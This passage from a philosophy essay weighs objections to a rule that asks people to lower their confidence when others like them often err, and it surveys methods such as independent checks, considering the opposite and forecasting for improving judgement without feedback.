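One problem is that the rule ignores how well she actually reasoned. If she did the calculation perfectly and an equally tired colleague made a foolish mistake, the rule gives both of them the same confidence. Some philosophers, including Michael Titelbaum, hold that a person who has reasoned correctly from her evidence should keep her conclusion. But the doctor cannot tell from her own point of view whether she is the one who reasoned correctly, so this advice is of little use when she has to decide whether to give the dose.

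It may also be unclear which group to compare a tired doctor with when she does a simple sum. Tired doctors in general may be right 60% of the time, tired doctors doing simple sums 90%, and this doctor 80%. Frequentists raise the same problem about the probability of one man's death. The more closely a group's situation resembles hers, the more weight its record deserves.

The rule can also undermine itself. Philosophers disagree about it, and their record on disputed questions is hard to defend, so someone who follows the rule seems to have a reason to doubt it. Adam Elga replies that any basic rule for weighing opinions must exempt itself, since otherwise following it could mean giving it up. The exemption makes the rule consistent, but critics may find it too convenient.

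David Hume described a further danger in 1739. He argued that a person who is 95% sure of something should also doubt her estimate of her own reliability, then doubt that second judgement, and so on until no confidence remains. But doubt about an estimate does not always lower it. If the doctor thinks her real chance of being right is equally likely to be 50% or 70%, her confidence should still be 60%.

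These objections count against treating the rule as absolute, but not against its main point. A person who learns that people like her often get a certain kind of question wrong should become less confident, unless she has independent reason to think she is an exception. Feeling sure is not such a reason, because the people who got it wrong usually felt sure too.

An independent check can restore much of the lost confidence. Suppose that a second tired doctor, also right 60% of the time, does the calculation separately and gets the same dose. If two doctors who are both wrong would arrive at the same wrong number only one time in ten, the chance that the dose is right is

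0.6 × 0.6 / (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.1) ≈ 0.96

On a yes-or-no question, two people who are both wrong always give the same wrong answer, so their agreement raises the chance that they are right only to 69%. Moral questions often have this form, and people who share a culture or training may also share a bias, which would make their agreement even weaker evidence.

### What people can do without feedback

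Resolving to be unbiased is the least promising method. In 1984 Charles Lord and his colleagues asked students to evaluate research on the death penalty. Telling them to be fair made little difference. It helped more to ask them whether they would have judged the same study the same way if its results had favoured the other side. People can ask themselves this question on any subject, but an experiment with students on one topic does not show how well it works elsewhere.

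She can also read both versions of a case. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants gave less extreme answers to the second disaster problem after seeing a similar one with the opposite wording. Encouraging them to imagine other descriptions did not help, so it is probably better to have someone else write the second version. If her verdict changes, she knows it is unstable but not which verdict is right. The participants' less extreme answers may also reflect a wish to appear consistent. *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* disputes the claim that order effects like these show people changing their moral opinions by reasoning about consistency.

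Horvath recommends that philosophers always give arguments for their judgements about cases, even when their intuitions are strong, so that others can examine the reasons. This is sensible, but nobody has shown that it makes the judgements more accurate, and each argument adds steps that could be wrong.

People working on the same question can each write down their answer and reasons before discussing it, which keeps their errors more independent. They can then argue with those who disagree. There is strong evidence that discussion helps when one person can demonstrate the right answer to the others, but only weak evidence that it helps when no one can.

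Many questions that seem to have no answer contain parts that can be checked. Someone who asks whether a country should abolish prison sentences for minor crimes has to decide how much punishment people deserve, and she can't check that judgement against any result. But she also has to predict how the crime rate would change, and she can put a number on that forecast and compare it with what happened in places that have tried the policy.
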